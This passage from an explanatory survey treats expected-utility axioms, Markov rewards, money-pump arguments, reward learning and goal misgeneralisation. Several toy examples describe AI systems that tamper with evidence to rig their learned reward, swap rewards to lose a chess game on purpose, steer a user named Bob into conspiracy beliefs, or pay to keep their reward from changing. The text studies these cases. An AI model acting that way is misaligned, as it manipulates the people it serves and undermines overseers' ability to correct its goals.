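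Requiring a simple utility function helps less than one might expect. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about program length implies that Dewey's function need not be much longer than the trader's real goal and planning procedure combined.

The observer can also ask for a full ranking of lotteries instead of a record of choices. Dewey's function gives 0 to every history in which the trader departs from the policy, so it implies that the trader is indifferent between keeping the 4 coins one morning and burning down the stall. If the trader prefers to keep the coins, the function does not represent the trader's preferences.

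### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a ranking of lotteries fits expected utility exactly when it satisfies four axioms. In these axioms, *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* denotes a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
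- *Independence*: if the agent prefers *A* to *B*, then it prefers *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* to *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for every *C* and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then some lottery between *A* and *C* is better than *B* and another is worse than *B*.

A ranking satisfies all four exactly when some utility function represents it by expected value.

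An agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome violates independence. It prefers a sure 10 coins to a sure 4. Mixing each with an equal chance of getting nothing produces two fair tosses, one between 10 coins and nothing and the other between 4 coins and nothing. The worst outcome of both tosses is nothing, so the agent is indifferent between them, but independence requires it to prefer the toss for 10.

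The agent can fix this by breaking ties as leximin does, comparing the chance of the worst outcome, then that of the next worst, and so on. It then prefers the toss for 10, and its ranking satisfies independence. But it still violates continuity, because it prefers a sure 4 coins to any lottery between 10 coins and nothing, even if the chance of nothing is one in a million.

The maximin agent of the earlier sections averages over known odds and looks for the worst case only among states with unknown odds. It violates independence in another way, because it ranks the acts (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally but strictly prefers a fair coin toss between them.

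Some goals may violate completeness or continuity for reasons unrelated to caution. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a numerical reward can't express a goal with incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a designer might want a system to put safety before speed, however large the gain in speed, which violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such goals, with several rewards in order of priority, much like the ranked lists of priors that restored weak dominance.

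### When a goal is a sum of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns a policy that makes the expected total high. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

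Some researchers treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories. If the ranking satisfies the four axioms, each history has a utility. A designer can then reward each step with the change in utility it causes, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Researchers therefore usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

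The trader's utility for money shows what a Markov reward requires. Suppose the trader works on Monday and Tuesday, cares about the total number of coins *x*, and faces the same situation on Tuesday whatever they earned on Monday.

| Utility of *x* coins in total | How Monday's earnings affect Tuesday | What represents the goal |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Not at all | A plain sum of rewards |
| 1 − e^(−*x*/10) | They change the stakes but not the ranking | Rewards and a multiplier |
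| √*x* | They can change the ranking | A reward that depends on Monday's earnings |

Suppose a trader's utility is √*x*, where *x* is the total number of coins earned over Monday and Tuesday. If the trader earned nothing on Monday, a sure 4 coins on Tuesday has an expected utility of 2, so the trader prefers it to a fair toss between 10 coins and nothing, which has an expected utility of 1.58. After earning 100 coins on Monday, the same trader prefers the toss, by 10.24 to 10.20. This violates what Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call *memorylessness*, the requirement that the ranking of possible futures from a given situation not depend on the past.

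They prove that a ranking satisfies memorylessness and the four axioms exactly when each step *t* has a reward *r(t)* and a positive multiplier *m(t)* such that

$$u(t\cdot\tau)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(\tau),$$

where *τ* is whatever follows the step. The exponential utility in the table's middle row has this form. If the trader earns *k* coins on Monday and *y* on Tuesday,

$$1-e^{-(k+y)/10}=\big(1-e^{-k/10}\big)+e^{-k/10}\big(1-e^{-y/10}\big).$$

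Earning 10 coins on Monday therefore has a reward of 0.63 and a multiplier of 0.37. Earning another 10 on Tuesday adds only 0.23, instead of the 0.63 it would add after a Monday with no coins.

A plain sum of rewards requires every multiplier to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain this by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Let *τ₁* and *τ₂* be two pasts that lead to the same situation, let *L* and *M* be lotteries over what follows, and let *N* and *K* be any other lotteries. The agent must rank

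$$p(\tau_1\cdot L)+(1-p)N \quad\text{against}\quad p(\tau_1\cdot M)+(1-p)K$$

the same way after *τ₁* is replaced by *τ₂* on both sides. In effect, the amount the agent would give up elsewhere to get *L* instead of *M* can't depend on the past. The exponential trader violates this axiom, because a good Tuesday is worth less after a good Monday.

Bowling and colleagues take a middle course. Their extra axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that putting step *t* before two futures shrink the difference between them by a factor *γ(t)* between 0 and 1:

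$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

The axiom is an indifference between two lotteries, so it doesn't presuppose a utility function. This axiom and the original four all hold exactly when a Markov reward and a discount *γ(t)* for each step represent the goal. The exponential trader satisfies it as long as no day brings a loss. Losing 5 coins on Monday would give a multiplier of about 1.65, which is too large.

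### Goals that no reward on single steps can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a robot on a grid whose task is to keep moving in any one direction. The state includes only the robot's position. Always moving left or always moving up is acceptable, but moving left on some squares and up on others is not. No Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal and all the others suboptimal.

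They also give a smaller example with two situations, adapted here to the trader. The trader alternates between a harbour stall and a market stall, and should sell ice cream at one and newspapers at the other, but it doesn't matter which is sold where. Let the rewards for ice cream and newspapers be *a* and *b* at the harbour, and *c* and *d* at the market. Selling ice cream at the harbour and newspapers at the market must earn more than selling newspapers at both, so *a* + *d* > *b* + *d*, which means *a* > *b*. The opposite arrangement must earn more than selling ice cream at both, so *b* + *c* > *a* + *c*, which means *b* > *a*, and no rewards can satisfy both conditions.

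If the situation also included what the trader sold at the last stall, a reward of 1 for selling something different would be enough. Bowling and colleagues say the original failure occurs because the trader's preferences violate their extra axiom: which product is better to sell at one stall depends on what the trader sold at the other.

Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tested, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

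*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal only if the set consists of all policies that choose, in each situation, from a fixed list of best actions. So no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the unique best policy, because always playing rock would be just as good. The same applies to a worst-case goal. A maximin trader who could randomise did best with a mixture of ice cream and umbrellas, but no reward makes that mixture strictly better than both of its parts.

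Goals that penalise risk cause a different difficulty. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is the average total minus *λ* times the variance. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding 1 only after receiving 0 gives a total of exactly 1, which is better when *λ* is above 2. An agent that doesn't remember the first number can't follow this policy, and a Markov reward can't require it.

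Recording the first number, which Bowling and colleagues say solves the problem, does let a reward produce the right policy. But no reward can reproduce the goal's whole ranking of lotteries, because the goal also violates independence. When *λ* is 3, the goal ranks a sure 1 above a sure 0, yet it ranks a fair toss between 1 and 0 below a sure 0, because the toss scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

A hard limit has a similar effect. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Plan *A* earns 2 with a safety score of 0, plan *B* earns 3 with a score of −1, and plan *C* earns 0 with a score of 2. *B* breaks the limit, so the company ranks *A* above *B*. But an even mixture of *A* and *C* earns 1 on average, while an even mixture of *B* and *C* earns 1.5 and meets the limit with an expected safety score of 0.5. The company therefore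 prefers the mixture containing *B*, which violates independence.

### The argument from exploitation

Some writers on AI expect capable systems to satisfy the four axioms anyway, because violating them would be costly. Stephen Omohundro argued this in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea, for instance in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into these claims:

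- An agent that violates any of the axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Such a series is a *money pump*.
- Advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, because they would interfere with acting competently.
- Knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The minimax-regret agent's three costly swaps showed that cyclic preferences allow a money pump. A money pump for incomplete preferences is less obvious, but we can build one from the incomparable acts in the discussion of dominance. Let the utilities on a dry and a wet day be *A* = (1.1, 0.1), *A*⁻ = (1, 0) and *B* = (0, 1). The trader prefers *A* to *A*⁻ but has no preference between either of them and *B*. A trader who starts with *A* may swap it for *B*, and then swap *B* for *A*⁻. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they leave the trader with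 0.1 less utility whether the day is dry or wet.

### Refusing the losing trade

*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by Elliott Thornley, argues that a trader with incomplete preferences can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up *A*, the trader refuses *A*⁻ and keeps *B*. Since the trader doesn't prefer *A*⁻ to *B*, refusing it doesn't violate any preference.

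The rule would force the trader to act against a preference if it ruled out *P*, which is worse than the rejected *A*, and left only *Q*, which is worse than *P*. But if strict preference is transitive, *Q* is also worse than *A*, so every available option is worse than *A*. A trader who had foreseen this would have kept *A*.

This proof assumes that the trader knows which offers are coming. Without that knowledge, a trader who follows the rule can still lose by playing safe on both Monday and Tuesday. Thornley replies that such losses may come from the trader's lack of knowledge rather than a fault in the trader's preferences. That defence is reasonable, but a designer who wants to avoid losses still has a reason to give the system a fixed prior.

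Thornley examines the theorems cited for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies, and finds that none of them proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose for certain, restrict beliefs but not preferences. Wald's theorem on undominated procedures assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for the separate axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

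One critic answered in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. If it pays 2 coins to move from *w₁* to *w₂*, pays 2 more to move to *w₃*, and then moves back to *w₁* for free, it loses 4 coins. An agent that can't be money-pumped must therefore demand payment for the last switch. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and that it assumes completeness because the agent puts a price on every switch. The two eventually agreed that no theorem derives expected utility from the absence of dominated strategies alone. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake, because the critic thinks a short description of a theorem needn't list every assumption.

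Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that a critic has to argue more convincingly against completeness. But the argument from exploitation is supposed to establish completeness, and an agent that foresees its offers and follows Thornley's rule can have incomplete preferences without being exploited.

Defenders can make a stronger reply by looking at the agent's policy as a whole. *A fungibility theorem* considers an agent with several values, and assumes that for any two policies there is a third whose score on each value is a weighted average of theirs. The earlier theorem on mixtures then applies, with values in place of states, so if no other policy scores higher on every value, the agent's policy maximises some weighted sum of the values. Even if the agent can't compare its values, an observer who sees one undominated policy can describe it as maximising a single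 number. But the observer gets the weights from the policy itself, and if the agent has incomplete preferences, describing its policy in another environment may require different weights.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour, though he doesn't argue this in detail. His main objection concerns continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. The closest case is an agent that prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, but also prefers *B* to any lottery between *A* and *C*. If it prefers *A* minus a penny to *B*, it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of *C*, however small. The payment is not a certain loss, though it may look excessive, because it might have prevented *C*. The leximin agent behaves in this way, so the argument gives it no reason to change.

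Even if there were a successful money pump for every axiom, we would still not know what the agent values. The trader who throws coins into the harbour loses money every day, but loses nothing of value under Dewey's utility function. An observer can call this behaviour exploitable only by assuming that the trader wants to keep the coins. Bales therefore thinks that modelling how an advanced system decides may matter less than finding out what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

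## Does an agent whose reward is learned or changes maximise one expected utility?

The agents discussed so far each had one goal throughout. Designers of learning systems often have no single, fixed goal to give them. They may have a system learn what its user wants, train it on thousands of tasks with different rewards, or build an assistant for a person whose wishes change. The reward isn't fixed in any of these cases, but whether one expected utility fits the agent depends on what varies.

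| What isn't fixed | Does one expected utility fit? |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know its reward and can't affect what it learns | Yes, with a prior over the possible rewards |
| Designers train the system on many rewards | Often, with the mix of training tasks as the prior |
| The agent can influence which reward it learns | Yes, with a utility function over whole histories, though the agent may choose acts that are worse by every candidate reward |
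| The reward changes over time | Only once someone decides which reward counts when |

### A fixed reward that the agent doesn't know

Suppose the trader buys a robot and leaves it at the stall for a morning. The robot has time to sell newspapers or to clean, but not both. Its designers have given it two candidate reward functions, *R₁* and *R₂*, and only one of them matches what the trader wants.

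| Task | Reward by *R₁* | Reward by *R₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | 4 |

We can treat the candidate rewards as states. If the robot gives each of them probability ½, the expected utility of a task *a* is

$$EU(a)=\tfrac12 R_1(a)+\tfrac12 R_2(a).$$

Selling is worth 5 and cleaning is worth 2, so the robot sells. A robot that knew its reward was the average of *R₁* and *R₂* would do the same, so this choice doesn't show whether the robot is uncertain.

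The two robots behave differently when evidence is available. Suppose the trader has left a note under the counter that names the right reward. After reading it, the uncertain robot would sell if the reward is *R₁* and clean if it is *R₂*, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 on average. It would therefore give up as much as 2 units of reward to read the note, whereas the robot whose known goal is the average would give up nothing.

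The uncertain robot is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. It has a prior over rewards, updates it on evidence, and assigns the utility *R(a)* to doing *a* when *R* is the right reward.

However, the designers must choose the relative scale of the two rewards. If they multiply *R₂* by 3, cleaning has an average reward of 6 and the robot cleans. But *R₂* and 3*R₂* rank all lotteries the same way, so neither is a better description of that goal on its own.

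A robot without a prior would be totally ignorant of its reward and need one of the criteria for ignorance. Under minimax regret it sells, because selling can fall short of the better task by at most 4, while cleaning can fall short by 10. Under maximin the two tasks tie at 0, but if the robot can randomise, it sells with probability 2/7, which gives an expected reward of about 2.9 under either reward function.

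### Learning a prior from many tasks

Designers can also produce an agent that acts on a prior they never wrote down. In *meta-learning*, they train a neural network with a memory on many short tasks drawn at random from a collection. Only what happens during a task indicates which task it is. Training adjusts the network to raise its average reward over the collection, which is an expected utility with each task's frequency as its prior probability. A perfectly trained network should therefore act like a Bayesian whose prior is the mix of training tasks.

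In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible policy. In ten, the network predicted the next observation in a sequence, and in the other four it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In one of those four tasks, the researchers drew each machine's chance of paying out from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and gave the network 20 plays.

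A Bayesian player with that prior starts with an estimate of ½ for each machine. After *s* wins and *f* losses on a machine, the estimate becomes (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). The player has a reason to try a less familiar machine, because what it learns may help with later plays. To play optimally, it needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine.

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task. The networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agent's. The researchers also tested whether each agent's memory could replace the other's. The Bayesian agent could simulate the networks accurately, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian agent well. The researchers suspect that the networks store unnecessary detail. For example, a network may remember heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both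 contain the same evidence about a coin.

These results depend on the network being able to represent the best policy and on training finding it. Either condition can fail in harder tasks, where researchers usually can't calculate the best policy to check. The training mix is also of little use for predicting how a network will act in a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

A Bayesian agent treats unknown odds the same way as known odds, so it wouldn't show the pattern Ellsberg predicted for people. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed the training to produce agents that avoid unknown odds. They added an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and the agent learned from experience how to respond to the disagreement.

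They illustrate the idea with two boxes of marbles. The marbles in one box have known payoffs that average zero, while those in the other have unknown payoffs. An agent that cares only about averages, and treats payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 as equally likely for each unknown marble, is indifferent between the boxes. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility, taking its priors from the ensemble, chooses the box with known payoffs. This agent becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, because its priors come to agree.

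Grau-Moya and colleagues report that their training made agents sensitive to ambiguity. As in Ellsberg's experiment, a single prior can't explain this kind of caution. The training still maximises average reward, but over experience that the researchers modified. So an expected utility can describe what the training optimises even when no single prior over the urn's contents fits the trained agent's bets.

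### Training by the criteria for ignorance

Designers often don't know how common each task will be when people use the system. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, treat this as a choice under ignorance. For example, a designer may want a robot to reach a goal in a maze but not know where the walls will be. Each layout is a state, and each policy the robot could learn is an act. The paper matches three ways of picking training layouts to three decision criteria.

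| Training scheme | Layouts it uses | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Layouts drawn uniformly at random | Insufficient reason |
| Minimax adversary | Layouts that give the robot the lowest reward | Maximin |
| PAIRED | Layouts where the robot falls furthest short of a second robot | Minimax regret |

Random layouts rarely contain the long walls of a real maze, so the robot gets little practice with them. An adversary that chooses layouts to make the robot fail can wall off the goal completely. The robot then learns nothing, because every policy does equally badly.

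PAIRED avoids this by training two robots, a *protagonist* and an *antagonist*, alongside an adversary that builds the mazes. The adversary's score is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's, which estimates the protagonist's regret. Walling off the goal scores zero because both robots fail. To score well, the adversary must build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore become harder as the protagonist improves. In the experiments, robots trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained by either of the other schemes.

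Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and rewards divide clearly into successes and failures. The division is clear when the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. An invented example with eleven mazes shows why the other two criteria can fail.

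| Policy | Each of nine easy mazes | One hard maze | One maze with no way out | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fast | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Rewards of 10 or more are successes and rewards of 1 or less are failures. Insufficient reason selects the fast policy because its small gains in nine mazes outweigh its failure in the hard one. Maximin also selects the fast policy, because its lowest reward is slightly higher than the careful policy's. Minimax regret selects the careful policy, because failing in a solvable maze gives a regret of at least 9, which is more than any difference between two successes or two failures.

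Minimax-regret training can still produce an agent that maximises expected utility. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the adversary's side can do better by changing its own strategy, the protagonist has the smallest possible average regret over the adversary's mix of mazes. Because the antagonist's reward doesn't depend on what the protagonist does, the protagonist also has the highest possible average reward over that mix. An observer can therefore describe it as maximising expected reward, with the adversary's mix as its prior. But this prior comes from the training scheme and contains no information about which mazes are common. The prior can also change when the designer adds new options, just as the trader switched when umbrellas became available.

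### When the agent can influence what it learns

The uncertain robot could read the trader's note but couldn't alter it. In many systems, though, the agent's behaviour affects the evidence about its reward, for instance when it learns from a person it can mislead. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways in which such learning can depend on the agent.

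They describe a learning process by the probability *P(R | h)* that it gives to each reward function *R* after a complete history *h*.

- The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the probability of each reward, and the agent's history is only evidence about those facts. Otherwise it is *influenceable*.
- The process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the *expected* reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by the probability of learning each. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

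Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can be influenceable. In the main example, a child asks either parent, and that parent's answer determines whether the child will become a banker or a doctor.

| What the child expects | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Influenceable but unriggable |
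| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact. If their answers are independent, they may disagree, and then the career depends on which parent the child asks. But the child can't predict the answers, so the chance of learning each reward is ½ whichever parent the child asks. A child who knows that the parents will give different answers can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

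To see what rigging does to an agent's choices, suppose the trader's robot can tamper with the note. If it leaves the note alone, it learns *R₁* or *R₂* with probability ½ each. If it tampers, it is certain to learn *R₁*, at a cost of 1 by either reward. The robot values a policy π by the reward function it ends up with:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

| Plan | Average reward by *R₁* | Average reward by *R₂* | The robot's value |
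|---|---|---|---|
| Force *R₁*, then sell | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Read the note honestly and do as it says | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Sell whatever the note says | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The robot forces *R₁*, but selling regardless of the note would yield 10 instead of 9 under *R₁*, and 0 instead of −1 under *R₂*, so it strictly dominates the robot's choice if we treat the candidate rewards as states. The robot gives selling regardless a low value because, half the time, it would learn *R₂* and count the morning's sales as worthless.

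Even so, one utility function represents this robot. Armstrong and colleagues define a reward on whole histories,

$$U(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

A history in which the robot forces *R₁* and sells has utility 9. Honestly learning *R₁* and selling has utility 10, learning *R₂* and cleaning has utility 4, and learning *R₂* and selling has utility 0. The expected values of *U* for the three plans are 9, 7 and 5, as in the table. Forcing *R₁* isn't dominated under *U*, because selling regardless yields 0 whenever the note supports *R₂*.

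Unlike the utility function that Dewey can build for any policy, *U* can be used to predict what the robot will do. It comes from the candidate rewards and the learning process, so an observer can write it down before the robot acts. For example, if the penalty for tampering were *c* instead of 1, forcing *R₁* would be worth 10 − *c*, and the robot would stop doing it once *c* exceeded 3.

A fixed weighting of the two rewards can't represent the same choice. With positive weights *w₁* and *w₂*, forcing *R₁* is worth 9*w₁* − *w₂* and selling regardless is worth 10*w₁*, which is always larger by *w₁* + *w₂*. So a designer who wanted the robot to serve some combination of *R₁* and *R₂* has built an agent with a different goal.

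Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every candidate reward. For any riggable process, the agent does choose such a policy under some relabelling of the candidate rewards. They also prove that an unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, if we allow enough possible environments. An agent with an unriggable process therefore acts as if it had a prior over a fixed, unknown reward.

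The rewards in that description can be strange, though. If the child's parents answer independently, the fixed reward when both would answer "banker" is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. An unriggable process can also defeat the designer's purpose. Suppose a coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. White and black each still have a ½ chance of being the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the program swaps the rewards and loses.

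### Asking too much or too little

Armstrong and colleagues tested simple learning agents in a grid version of the career example. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker reward, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is nearer than the mother. A standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it gives each reward probability ½.

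A second agent has an uninfluenceable learning process. Whatever it does, it learns the reward it would have learned by following a default policy of going to the mother. The researchers take her answer as correct and judge both agents by it.

| What the parents will answer | What the standard agent does | Value by its own learning | Correct reward | Second agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
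| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents will give different answers, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but still goes to ask her, because only her actual answer makes the money worth 10. When both parents would answer "doctor", the agent avoids them, because it values the money at 5 until told otherwise. An ordinary Bayesian would neither go to ask the mother nor avoid the parents, since it already believes what it is certain to hear.

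The second agent's process works for any kind of learning. An instruction to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now is riggable, because the agent can write in the envelope itself. The agent can't rig an instruction to maximise what that person would have written if nobody had switched it on, because its own writing is no evidence of that. But designers have to specify the default policy and the meaning of the answer in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to be able to correct the agent later can't simply demand an unriggable process.

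### When the reward changes over time

A robot whose reward changes can waste money if it maximises only its current reward. Suppose the robot's reward favours ice cream on Monday and newspapers from Tuesday on, and always values coins. On Monday, the robot pays a coin to change Wednesday's delivery from newspapers to ice cream. On Tuesday, it pays another coin to change it back. Doing nothing would have been better by both rewards. No utility function over final holdings fits both payments, as with the trader who paid to swap goods and then to swap them back.

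A robot that foresaw Tuesday's reward wouldn't pay on Monday for a change it expected to undo. But it might pay to keep its reward the same, since the new reward would lead it to make choices that are bad by Monday's reward.

The same issue arises when a system serves a person whose preferences change, perhaps because of the system itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in a situation *s* and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes whatever affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system takes an action *a*, which can change both *s* and θ. Each θ has its own reward function *R_θ*, which can evaluate any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state.

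In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. In his original state, Bob gives a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. Seeing them puts him in an influenced state, in which he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing more. The totals over three steps are as follows.

| Plan | By Bob's original reward | By his influenced reward | By the reward he has at each step |
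|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracies | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | 300 | 100 |

A different plan is best under each of Bob's two rewards. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward the person could come to have.

One could try to remove the ambiguity by treating θ as part of the situation. The system then has a single reward function, *R(s, θ, a) = R_θ(s, a)*, and maximises its expected sum as usual. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works mathematically, and prove a more general result. For any utility function over whole histories, including the changes in θ, they construct an ordinary decision process with the same optimal policies. Each situation in that process includes everything that has happened so far, and the reward at the end is the history's utility.

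But someone still has to choose that utility function. The single reward above scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. With three or more steps, a system maximising it therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which counts as a success under that reward. A system maximising only his original reward would leave him alone. Both systems maximise one expected utility, so the formal result doesn't show whose judgement should count.

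Carroll and colleagues argue that the numbers may not be enough to settle this question. In another example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her problem has exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana, and no rule that depends only on the structure can do both.

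One objection is that the model omits what distinguishes the two cases, such as how each person views the influence. The researchers agree that their argument depends partly on this omission, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people in practice.

They compare eight possible objectives, and each either permits influence that seems undesirable or leaves the system with very little to do.

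- *Reward at each step* resembles how recommender systems learn from clicks, and can make it worthwhile to change what users want.
- *Final reward* judges the whole history by the person's last cognitive state. Even in a single step, it favours showing Bob conspiracies.
- *Initial reward* can lock in the person's first preferences. It can also make the person miserable. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into it and keeps him there.
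- *Unambiguous desirability* allows a policy only if every possible reward ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Among these policies, the system picks one that no other allowed policy improves on by some reward without doing worse by another.

The last objective applies the idea of dominance to a person's different selves, and it leaves similar gaps. The system doesn't have to decide which self matters more, but it can't follow a policy if any self would rather it did nothing. In Bob's case, the original Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the only allowed policy is to do nothing.

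### Why the training reward may not be the system's goal

All these answers describe the best policy for a given reward, but a trained system may pursue something else. Training uses the reward to adjust the system's parameters, which designers often keep fixed afterwards. The trained system need not represent the reward or receive any more of it. The networks that matched a Bayesian agent did so on the kinds of task they had been trained on.

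Suppose designers train a mouse in a video game to find cheese, and the cheese is always in the corner of the maze. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn the same reward in every training level. Both policies maximise expected reward with the training levels as the prior, so the reward and that prior don't determine which one the mouse learns. If the designers later move the cheese, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will still navigate the maze skilfully, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

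A few levels with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough to teach the mouse to look for it. If these make up 1 percent of training, a mouse that always goes to the corner still finds the cheese 99 percent of the time, so correcting it would raise its average reward only slightly. Minimax regret gives these rare levels more weight, because a mouse that goes to the corner in one of them falls short of the best possible result by the full value of the cheese, however rarely such levels occur.

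*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests this reasoning using *distinguishing levels*, where the true goal and a substitute goal require different behaviour. In theory, if a policy pursues the substitute at the expense of the true goal, a regret-seeking adversary should select distinguishing levels where that policy has high regret. In the experiments, adversaries did select distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would, except with one method of estimating regret in a game called Keys and Chests.

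This was usually enough to correct the agent's goal. When 1 percent of levels in the game Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, every regret-based method produced agents that pursued the true goal, but training on randomly drawn levels did not. Some regret-based methods worked with even fewer distinguishing levels. In every game tested, regret-based training succeeded at some shares of distinguishing levels where training on randomly drawn levels failed.

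Regret-based training needs at least some distinguishing levels to select, though, and it can't correct a mistake in the designers' reward, because it uses that reward to measure regret.

The gap between reward and goal can also mislead an observer who tries to infer a criterion from a trained system's choices. Running to the empty corner looks like a dominated act if the observer assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but it maximises expected utility if the mouse's goal is to reach the corner.

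## Do language models choose as expected-utility maximisers?

Nobody writes down a utility function for a *large language model*, a neural network that produces text, whereas the designers of the mouse wrote down a reward for finding cheese. The model's developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large collection of writing. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly, and often to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. None of these objectives assigns a value to owning a kayak or to a fall in global poverty, so if a model's choices between such things fit a utility function, that function is a by-product of training.

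Language models are also convenient to test. A researcher can ask the same model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so that no answer influences the next.

### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

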